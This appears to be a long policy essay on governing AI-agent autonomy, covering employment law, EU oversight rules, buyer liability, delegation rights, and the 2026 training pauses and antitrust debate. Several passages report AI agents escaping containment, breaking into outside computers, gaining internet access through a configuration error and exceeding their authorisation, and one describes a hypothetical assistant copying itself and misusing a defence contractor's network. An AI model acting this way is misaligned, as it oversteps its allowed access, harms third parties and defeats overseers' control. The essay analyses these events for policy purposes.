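On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which covers only decisions to discipline or fire someone. Employers can't rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out that the law doesn't define "primarily". In effect, the law requires employers to use AI agents only as tool AI for these decisions.

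The law takes effect on 1 July 2027 and carries a penalty of $500 per violation, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). If checking a dismissal properly costs $120 of a manager's time, an employer who considered only the penalty would do the check if the chance of being caught without it was at least 24%. An earlier draft would have let workers sue for damages, but the final version leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. In 2025, the governor vetoed a broader bill that also covered hiring and promotion.

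Oversight duties could be especially useful against adopter rivalry. The two accounting firms in the earlier example bought agents that left them both worse off, because being the only firm without them would have been worse still. If a rule made both firms supervise their agents closely enough to remove the speed advantage, neither would have a reason to buy them. But a Californian firm may have competitors in Texas, where California's rule doesn't apply.

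### When approval becomes a formality

The usual objection to requiring human approval of an AI's work is that people will stop looking at what they approve. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the EU for relying on oversight without evidence that it works. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint, that too many people "perceive human oversight as a panacea". In Anthropic's test, paid testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, which supports these criticisms.

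A legal requirement for human approval would do little to change a buyer's choice if a formality could satisfy it. In the earlier invented example, supervision costs $25 a run and reduces failures from 10% to 2%, so it's worth paying for when a failure costs the buyer more than $312.50. If the law requires approval but an employee can give it by clicking a button, which costs $2 and prevents no failures, the buyer chooses between real supervision, at $32 a run with a 2% failure rate, and the click, at $9 a run with a 10% failure rate. Real supervision is worth the extra $23 when a failure costs more than $287.50, so the law has lowered the threshold by only $25.

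The AI Act requires developers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for reducing this bias between developers and the organisations using their systems. Awareness is also a weak remedy if an overseer has to approve 200 cases in a morning.

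California's requirement to look at other evidence seems better. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags an employee for chronic absence. The reviewer can't let the employer use that result if the employee's file shows protected leave, which the software's score alone wouldn't reveal. The European Commission's draft guidance is also meant to discourage token approval. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), a system that influences employment decisions may count as high-risk even if a person formally makes the final decision.

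McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that the human overseer needs a real job and that oversight "should cost a little up front and save us a great deal after". The savings depend on how much a failure costs and how many failures the overseer catches. A regulator could measure how many are caught by slipping known errors into the work that overseers review, as Anthropic did, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the Act requires such a test.

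Rivalry between developers could make oversight even more of a formality. Developers design the controls that overseers use, and a buyer who sees oversight as a nuisance may prefer the system that makes approval quickest.

### Making the buyer pay for mistakes

Liability leaves buyers free to choose whether to supervise an AI but changes what that choice costs them. In the invented example, a buyer who bears half the loss from a failure supervises only if the failure would cost more than $625. Making the buyer bear the whole loss lowers that threshold to $312.50. The buyer then supervises when a failure would cost $500 but still not when it would cost $100, because supervision would cost more than it saved. A blanket duty to supervise would waste money in such low-loss cases.

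Adopter rivalry added $10 to the cost of supervision in the earlier example. This raises the thresholds, but liability lowers them by the same proportion:

| Share of the loss the buyer expects to pay | Stops supervising below | With adopter rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| All | $312.50 | $437.50 |
| Half | $625 | $875 |
| A quarter | $1,250 | $1,750 |

Liability should therefore still work when buyers are competing hard. It also lowers what customers will pay for unsupervised agents, which gives developers less reason to compete to sell them. But a developer could try to win customers by promising to cover their losses. If it covered half, the buyer's threshold would rise back to $625. The developer would then have a reason to make the agent safer, but not to make the customer supervise it.

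Buyers can't lose more than they have, which weakens liability for rare disasters. Suppose supervision costs $25 a run and prevents one $1 million disaster in every 10,000 runs. It is then worth $100 a run, but a firm with only $100,000 to lose would value it at $10 a run and do without it.

Compulsory insurance could cover the rest of the damage, but its effect on supervision depends on how the insurer sets the premium. If a failure costs $500 and the insurer charges $10 a run for supervised use and $50 for unsupervised use, the buyer pays $42 in total with supervision and $57 without, and keeps supervising. If the insurer can't tell the difference and charges $30 either way, the buyer pays $62 with supervision and $37 without. Insurance would then encourage unsupervised use, which liability was supposed to discourage. An insurer could avoid this by asking for logs or refusing to cover unsupervised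 use. It would still need to estimate failure rates for agents that developers replace every few months, and last year's claims may not predict those rates well.

The case for buyer liability rests mostly on reasoning like this and on models such as Tsoy's, in which firms that pay for accidents invest more in safety. Comparing how closely firms supervise the same agent under different liability rules would be much better evidence.

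### Which agent acted, and who answers for it

A court can't make anyone pay for damage until it has traced the damage to someone. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a person who lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built by other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of the agents had routed the connection through a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and every company involved blames something else.

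Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems of identity. "Thin" identity means connecting each of an AI agent's actions to a human who may have to answer for it. "Thick" identity means telling the agents themselves apart, as lasting units with consistent goals, so that the law could penalise the one responsible. They think the law will need both, because people can't fully control agents that work for long periods without supervision.

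Thin identity matters more for the buyer's decision. A buyer who would owe the whole loss, but expects a court to trace only half of all failures, faces the same expected cost as one who always owes half, so the threshold is again $625. Agents that leave no records therefore weaken liability even if the law is strict.

Their solution to both problems is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. Each of its official actions would carry a digital certificate, so a court could always find the owners. The company would hold money and computing power in its own name, and could lose them in a lawsuit. Arbel and colleagues expect that AI managers that need these resources for their goals will guard them carefully and share control only with systems that have the same goals. This might make autonomous agents easier to govern, but it would hardly encourage people to supervise them.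 The owners might be liable only for harm they could reasonably have prevented, so they could even set up an A-corp to limit their losses.

Courts have barely started on these questions. Perplexity, an American AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with an agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the agent out, then sued under laws against unauthorised computer access. In August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted an order against Perplexity because, on the evidence so far, it was the user who had accessed Amazon's computers. The court called the agent "a tool, not a person", according to Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard?* (2026).

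The ruling depended on how Comet works. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that Comet sends screenshots to Perplexity and gets instructions back, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. A court might decide differently about an agent that runs on its developer's servers. The case also concerned access to computers and doesn't settle who pays when an agent orders the wrong thing. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider.

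For organisations, the European Commission defines the deployer as whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use an AI system and for how it is used, even without technical control over it. This definition makes it harder for a buyer to blame the software, but a firm could still avoid being the deployer by outsourcing the work and not asking about the tools. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's guidelines on AI transparency, a company isn't a deployer if it hires an advertising agency and lets the agency choose the tools.

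### Delegation rights

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity also raises the question of who should decide whether someone can use an agent. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let an automated proxy do what the holder could already do by hand, and nothing more. The holder can withdraw this authority at any time. The paper models a user, an agent's developer and a platform such as a shopping site, and compares three answers to the question of who should decide.

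Under platform control, the site can block any agent. This helps it stop fraud and protect other people's data, but it also lets the site wait until the user and developer have invested in making the agent work there, then demand a share of the gains. Because the user and developer expect this, they invest too little. Under user control, the site has to accept the agent. The user and developer then invest, but they neglect risks to the site and to strangers. Under certified delegation, the site must accept an agent that meets a standard but can block the rest. The standard could require clear authorisation, records that an auditor can check, limits on how fast the agent acts and an easy way to withdraw permission.

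An example with numbers that aren't from the paper shows the trade-off. The user and developer can spend 6 on an agent that produces 10 in value but causes 5 in harm to others. If the site can demand half of the 10, they would get back only 5, so they wouldn't start. Certification costs them another 2 and reduces the harm to 1.

| Who decides | Gain to user and developer | Harm to others | Total |
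|---|---|---|---|
| The platform | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The user | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| The platform, unless the agent is certified | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Certification could perform worse with different numbers. Zhang and Xu find that platform control is better where privacy, identity or harm to third parties matters most. Their simulations illustrate how the model behaves and don't estimate effects in any real market.

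Certification probably wouldn't make people supervise their agents more. It could make them supervise less, because a buyer who knows that an agent keeps good records and that a site must admit it has more reason to leave it unsupervised. The benefit is that a court can find out what happened when something goes wrong. Competition for customers shouldn't weaken certification much, since a developer would need the certificate to reach the site's users. However, a site that sells its own agent has a reason to lobby for a standard that competitors can't meet.

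### Default settings

The European Commission proposed rules for shopping agents on 11 November 2026, as part of a Digital Fairness Act. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), consumers would have to choose, when first using an agent, whether to confirm every contract it proposes, only some (such as those above a certain price), or none. They could change the setting at any time. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) says there is no timeline for the proposal.

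A forced choice only stops a developer from deciding for people who would never have opened the settings. It doesn't make supervision easier or the consequences of mistakes more serious. If these people want autonomy, they will choose it and the rule will change little. About half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules to avoid some prompts when asking was still the default, so a default won't stop users who find it annoying enough from working around it.

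The rule would have more effect if rivalry were the stronger pressure, at least in the settings of consumer products, because developers would then have been pushing autonomy on indifferent customers. The share of people who chose no confirmation would also be useful evidence of how much autonomy people want when nobody has chosen for them, although the wording and order of the options would still influence their choices.

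If a merchant pays the agent's provider for proposing a purchase, or the provider has another conflict of interest, one clause requires the agent to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting the consumer chose. Developers that wanted to compete on autonomy would have a reason to give up commissions, because an agent funded by subscriptions could buy things unsupervised while one funded by commissions would have to keep asking. William Fry suggests that a retailer's own shopping assistant might never be allowed to buy from the retailer's catalogue without asking.

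The proposal leaves it to the national laws of the 27 member states to determine who bears the loss when an agent misunderstands an instruction. A consumer could therefore have a clear choice of settings without knowing what they might lose by choosing the riskier one.

### Procurement rules

Large buyers can set their own conditions without waiting for a general law. A hospital group could buy only agents that keep logs, have a stop button and ask before changing a patient's record. Its staff then couldn't turn off supervision to save time.

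Some rules of this kind already apply to public bodies, or soon will. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a public authority may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database. California requires an inventory of the high-risk decision systems that its agencies use or propose to buy. A government has to know which systems it has before it can set conditions for them, although an inventory doesn't itself require anyone to supervise them.

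If enough large buyers require supervision in their procurement rules, developers will compete to provide it, which makes *s* in the invented game negative. The permission controls in OpenAI's Frontier suggest that developers build such features when they want business customers. Small buyers can't bargain this way, and public buyers don't always want more caution. California's firing law has an exception for some defence and national security work, where rivalry between countries may push a government toward autonomy.

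### Products that need less autonomy

Customers who want fewer interruptions might still accept some supervision. Claude Code's users were much more selective about plans than about permission prompts, which suggests that a person could approve the plan, let the agent work within limits, and check the result. If this costs $10 a run instead of $25 and still cuts the failure rate from 10% to 4%, it is better than no supervision when a failure costs more than about $167. Cheaper supervision would then lower the threshold further than full liability did, and developers competing for customers would have a reason to provide it.

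Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and colleagues made a more radical proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories that might explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions and give the probability of each answer. Asked why a factory's machines keep failing, it might give a 70% probability to worn bearings and 20% to a faulty sensor. It wouldn't have goals of its own or try to please the person asking. Bengio and his colleagues hope it could speed up scientific research without the dangers they expect from highly capable agents.

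Gwern's argument is the obvious objection to Scientist AI. The factory's owner wants working machines and would pay more for a system that also ordered the bearings and scheduled the repair. A Scientist AI whose advice a person had to carry out would need a lower price or better results to offset what the buyer would pay for autonomy, which was up to $17 a run in the invented example. It could compete in research, where customers may be paying mostly for a good explanation, but it would have a harder time in travel booking. A customer could also connect it to a simple program that carries out whatever action it rates most likely to succeed, which would defeat much of the purpose of building a system that doesn't act on its own.

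Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using Scientist AI to check the actions of AI agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. If such a check cost $1 a run and cut unsupervised failures from 10% to 4%, the buyer would do without human supervision whenever a failure cost less than $1,200. Each unsupervised run would be safer, but buyers would have a reason to leave agents unsupervised on work where failures would be much more serious.

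Scientist AI is still a research project, so no sales figures show how many buyers would choose it over an agent. A developer that sold only Scientist AI would be at high risk of losing customers to rivals selling agents, unless customers preferred its caution or a rule restricted those rivals. The risk would be smaller if Scientist AI were used as a guard, since competing developers could all sell it along with their agents.

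### Agents that never reach a customer

The AI Act's high-risk duties would apply to an AI developer that used AI to choose job applicants, but they don't cover an agent that writes the developer's code or runs its experiments. California's law would stop the developer from relying solely on AI to fire a researcher, but wouldn't affect how the remaining researchers used AI. The proposed confirmation rule covers only agents that businesses offer to consumers.

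A developer would be liable if the agents it uses for its own research damaged someone else's property and the victim could trace them. But a developer racing to build more capable AI may expect to gain far more from faster research than it would ever pay in compensation. If customers bought fewer agents, developers would have less money for research but more spare computing power to run their own agents.

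## Measures that act on developers

Rules for buyers barely affect the agents that AI developers use in their own research. Slowing the trend toward autonomy there would mean slowing the developers themselves. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their own work while competitors continued, which makes the year a partial test of how much rivalry constrains a developer.

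### The pauses of 2026

The pauses followed several incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped the environments meant to contain them and, in some cases, broke into other organisations' computers.

On 18 August, OpenAI explained its first pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, to secure its research systems and monitor more of what the models did. It also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability its safety policy calls critical. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

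OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on 1 October, after the company had tightened security and barred internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed "internal inference" of its frontier models the same day, so the pause had also covered the company's own use of its models.

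On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

In another delay, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The delay became widely known on 30 November, when Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

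| Start or announcement | What the company held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI: two weeks of training on models meant for release | Training resumed by 18 August |
| July–August | OpenAI: its largest planned training run | The run was still on hold on 18 August |
| August | Anthropic: riskier training environments and external hacking tests | The training pause lasted several weeks |
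| 20 September | OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | Both resumed on 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by late November |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | January at the earliest |

### Whether one company can stop

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research. It says each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, who are in a position to know. Yet by mid-August OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared this to a motor race under a yellow flag,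 when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, although no formal agreement bound the AI companies.

The pressure was evidently resistible for a few weeks, but a pause after an incident doesn't show that it was weak. Suppose customer demand and rivalry mean that a developer in the invented game would gain 7 by building autonomous agents, and it expects to lose 4 from accidents. If a break-in persuades it that it would actually lose 8, it will stop, even though the pressure from customers and rivals hasn't changed.

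The August pause was also narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer-facing products continued. The pause therefore set OpenAI back somewhat in competing on capability but hardly at all in competing for customers.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring would take computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used, and said that securing its research had brought "great cost and delays". These new safeguards may be better evidence than the two-week pause, because a developer with close rivals will have to bear that burden for as long as it keeps the monitoring rule.

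Anthropic's November delay is a clearer test because, according to Amodei, no incident prompted it. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, six weeks without progress would set Anthropic back as much as twelve would have the year before.

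Progress didn't stop entirely, however. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for part of the delay. Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to areas such as security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees. A company that cared only about staying ahead would be unlikely to do that, unless it thought another incident would hurt it even more.

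Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that Anthropic decides when its security is good enough. The critic still believes the company moved something. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. In the same documents, it warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

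Competitors didn't visibly slow down to match. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Anthropic itself released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, though it later paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse. Customers thus had several new models available while developers were supposedly showing restraint. Most of these models would have been well into development by September, so a decision that month to slow down might not affect releases until 2027.

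Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, whereas one would expect a fall if fear of investors pushes developers to race. But the rise can't be taken as approval of the delay, because Tech Trenches adds that the company was joining a major share index that day, which forced some funds to buy.

Competition for staff may reward caution. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei on recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice. Amodei says he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Thezvi likes this but doubts that it makes up for Anthropic's part in the race, which also draws in other companies.

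### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei (2026) set out his general plan on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons are that AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry, and that the summer's incidents suggested a more capable group of agents, behaving just as badly, could do enormous damage within six to twelve months.

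He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models can, and an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading developer gives outside experts the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training methods.
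- **Coordination among developers.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- **Agreement between states.** Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step. Evaluators don't slow anyone down, but they could make a later agreement believable. In the prisoner's dilemma between developers, a promise is worth little unless someone can enforce it, and enforcement requires being able to see whether a company has broken it. Amodei's precedent is bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee.

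The second step is aimed at rivalry. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, describes how it might work. For example, if a model could exploit software flaws at a certain rate, its developer would have to pass agreed safety checks before developing it further or releasing it. Developers could also limit computing power, the kinds of training they do, or the use of AI to improve AI.

Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would also take in evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company xAI (also called SpaceXAI) makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had made a related proposal in July for a standards body that would test the most advanced models from every company.

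ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. The delay shows that a company can wait without an agreement, but not that it would wait as long as it should. Axios reported that President Trump rejected new guardrails altogether, saying the only one AI needed was a strong, smart president.

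Altman and Musk gave up nothing by agreeing in general terms, but they would have had to give something up under a limit on training. Their replies are therefore better evidence that developers saw the race as a problem than that developers were ready to leave it.

### Why a pact may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually apply one of two tests. They treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

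An agreement to improve products more slowly could count as a restriction on output, and Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement whose sole purpose is to restrict output. The firm contrasts a pact described as slowing capability growth together with one described as investing jointly in safety research while each developer sets its own timetable. A court would look much more favorably on the second, but developers would still be racing each other under it.

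In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a society of engineers defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Court did not accept that competition itself was the danger. Developers who say that racing makes AI unsafe would be making a rather similar argument.

Existing protections help mainly with the easier cases. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lets qualifying joint research ventures rely on the rule of reason and, if they notify the government, reduces the damages they may owe. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for a pacing agreement. That seems right, since the Act is meant to encourage joint research and a pacing agreement would have companies delay some research.

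Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes another model, a 2014 policy statement under which companies can share technical information about cyber threats. Developers could probably do much the same with warnings about agents that escape their test environments. But the statement doesn't settle whether developers may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. They can also ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance.

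*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes an antitrust class action that four consumers filed on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, and they want triple damages. Their evidence consists of public statements and press reports. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need an antitrust waiver, Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and an OpenAI executive had confirmed that the company was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

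*AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by late October, Musk's company was trying to separate itself from the case and take it to arbitration. The suit doesn't show that any company slowed down under an agreement, but it could still discourage an agreement by turning ordinary public support for pacing into possible evidence of a conspiracy.

### An exemption, or a cartel

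AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The argument for an exemption is that a developer that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, but developers could be taken to court if they coordinate. Guidance from officials would reassure developers somewhat, but it can't stop customers from suing.

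Antitrust officials are mostly unconvinced. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products and that the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety. Supporters of pacing dispute his first point, which assumes that each company can be careful alone without falling too far behind its rivals.

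In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought the companies' incentives were the real problem and the answer was to regulate them in advance.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the plan would protect Anthropic and other large companies from newcomers who can't afford to follow the rules. It adds that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Accenture might hesitate to report a client that pays it that much.

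The invented game shows why the accusation is hard to dismiss. A promise to keep supervision raises each developer's earnings from 8 to 10, and a cartel also raises its members' earnings. Their effect on everyone else distinguishes them. In the game, autonomy causes accidents costing 4 for each developer. If autonomy is worth only 2 to that developer's customers, the promise prevents accident losses greater than what the customers lose. If it is worth 7, the customers lose more than the accidents would have cost, although the developers still gain. A court would have to estimate how much customers value autonomy, and nobody has good figures for that.

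The effect of an agreement between developers also depends on what it limits. If they agree not to train models beyond a certain level of capability, smaller companies can catch up to that level, which should increase competition on price. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports the opposite worry, that a slowdown could entrench the largest developers just as others are trying to catch up. Entrenchment seems more likely if the rules bring large fixed costs. A $5 million audit equals 0.05% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but 10% for one that brings in $50 million.

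### Rules for every developer

A law would avoid some of these problems. Obeying the same law isn't collusion, and companies that obey it don't lose customers to a rival that ignores it, at least within the same country.

Illinois and New York have adopted audit laws, which let developers set their own pace but require them to account for their safety practices. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Audit laws can stop a company from gaining an advantage by quietly neglecting its own safety rules, but they do less to slow a race between companies that all pass their audits. They would also do little to ensure that customers supervise their agents, because a developer can follow its safety rules perfectly and still sell an agent that works all night unsupervised.

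The White House accord of 29 September covers more companies but commits them to less. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed that developers should monitor their models' capabilities, have an internal team verify their controls, use an external auditor and put a board committee in charge. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the 308-word document has no deadlines, named auditors or penalties. It also argues that every signatory already did most of what the accord lists, so the accord can't have slowed any of them. The accord might matter later, because it says such measures could eventually become law.

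In his November essay, Amodei asked for a federal law that would go further. It would require outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. It would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days, except for safety work.

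A waiting period before a developer can use a new model to build its successor acts almost entirely on rivalry over capability. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 120 days and immediately uses each one to help build the next. With a 90-day wait, each model could help for only the last 30 days, unless the developer took longer over the successor. The developer could still sell the new model from the first day, and customers could give it as much autonomy as they liked. The exception for safety work may be hard to police, since research that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful too.

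Brivael Le Pogam, a startup founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, objects that the plan doesn't address how to control the officials who would enforce it. This is a fair objection to any regulator that can stop an industry, but it applies less to a fixed waiting period than to a rule that lets officials judge each model.

### Rival states and open models

An American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. If the US government fears losing to China, it may refuse to slow American companies even when all of them would accept a limit. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei wants to protect the American lead by restricting chip exports to China and stopping Chinese developers from copying American models.

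ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the fear of losing ground to China if American developers slow down is exaggerated, because Chinese developers make much of their progress by following American ones. They train on the output of American models, buy cheaper versions of the same training material a few months later, and learn from American work which methods succeed. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average. American developers have roughly 16 times as much computing power, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months, and one estimate is that copying closes about half of that gap.

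If American developers kept their new models private for another six months, Chinese developers would also wait six months longer to learn from them, and the gap between the two might hardly change. Limits on American computing power or automated research would shrink the lead more, though probably not eliminate it. These estimates are based on scarce evidence about how much copying contributes to Chinese progress. A lead of months could also shrink quickly if a Chinese developer automated research first.

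On 25 September, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a wider dialogue on advanced AI, with another exchange due by November. These talks could reduce the risk of misunderstanding, but they do not limit AI development. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China called the American companies' proposals a "Cold War tactic". Beijing may suspect that a slowdown would preserve the American lead, and Amodei has said that he wants it to do so.

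Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken any of these schemes. They are about four months behind the best closed models. If the leading developers stopped improving their models for longer than that and open developers kept their pace, customers could download models as capable as the leaders' own. But open developers also learn from the leaders, so they would probably slow down too, and the gap would take longer to close.

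Copying may weaken measures on developers most where autonomy is concerned. ChinaTalk suggests that Chinese developers have copied most successfully in agentic coding. A developer can hide its model's reasoning, but customers still see which files the agent edits and which tests it runs, and a copier can check whether the resulting code works. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can also remove any requirement for human approval. Lawmakers can regulate the companies that publish such models, but they can't recall copies that people already have.

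### If every developer slowed down

Suppose all these difficulties were solved and every developer in the world stopped improving its models. If Anthropic is right about the deployment overhang, people would still be giving existing models less autonomy than the models could apparently handle, so they could go on extending that autonomy for some time.

An invented example shows how long this might take to become visible. Models can be trusted to work alone for 60 minutes, but customers typically allow only 20. Each month customers close a tenth of the gap. In one case the models stop improving, and in the other the trusted time doubles every six months.

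| Months later | Autonomy customers allow if models stop improving | Autonomy customers allow if models keep improving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 6 | 39 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 12 | 49 minutes | 106 minutes |

After three months the pause has made almost no difference. After a year it has prevented about two thirds of the increase, but autonomy has still more than doubled. None of the pauses of 2026 lasted long enough for an effect like this to show up in usage records, and customers kept getting new models despite them.

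Competition could speed up the process. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) suggests that developers who accepted a limit would compete more on price, reliability and tools, and that companies building products on existing models would gain. Better tools could include longer memory, automatic checks like those in Claude Code's auto mode, or connections to more of a company's systems. These would all make it easier to leave an agent alone without requiring a more capable model. An agreement could cover them too, but developers would then be agreeing on which features to sell, which is even harder to defend under antitrust law.

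A limit on capability might also miss some of what makes agents autonomous. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a threshold for how well a model predicts text and not pass it until they can monitor such models properly. He admits that the measure doesn't directly track the tasks people care about, and that techniques for better reasoning can make a model more capable without changing its score. A developer could therefore stay within the threshold and still train an agent to work longer on its own.

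The counter-argument is that many new uses can't begin until the models improve. Trust couldn't make up for what Auto-GPT's model was unable to do, and OpenClaw succeeded only with much better models. If today's customers leave their agents alone for only 20 minutes because the agents go wrong after that, the overhang in the example doesn't exist, and autonomy would stop rising almost as soon as the models stopped improving.

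A worldwide pause in capability growth would probably slow the spread of autonomy into difficult or dangerous work more than it would slow the growing autonomy of agents that people already use. A programmer whose agent already passes its tests could stop watching it even during a pause. A hospital that won't let an agent change prescriptions because it makes too many mistakes needs a better agent, and a pause would delay that.

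Even without better models, developers could likewise let existing agents run more experiments in their own research with fewer checks, unless the agreement also covered that. Customers' usage records wouldn't show this, so embedded evaluators would have to look for it.
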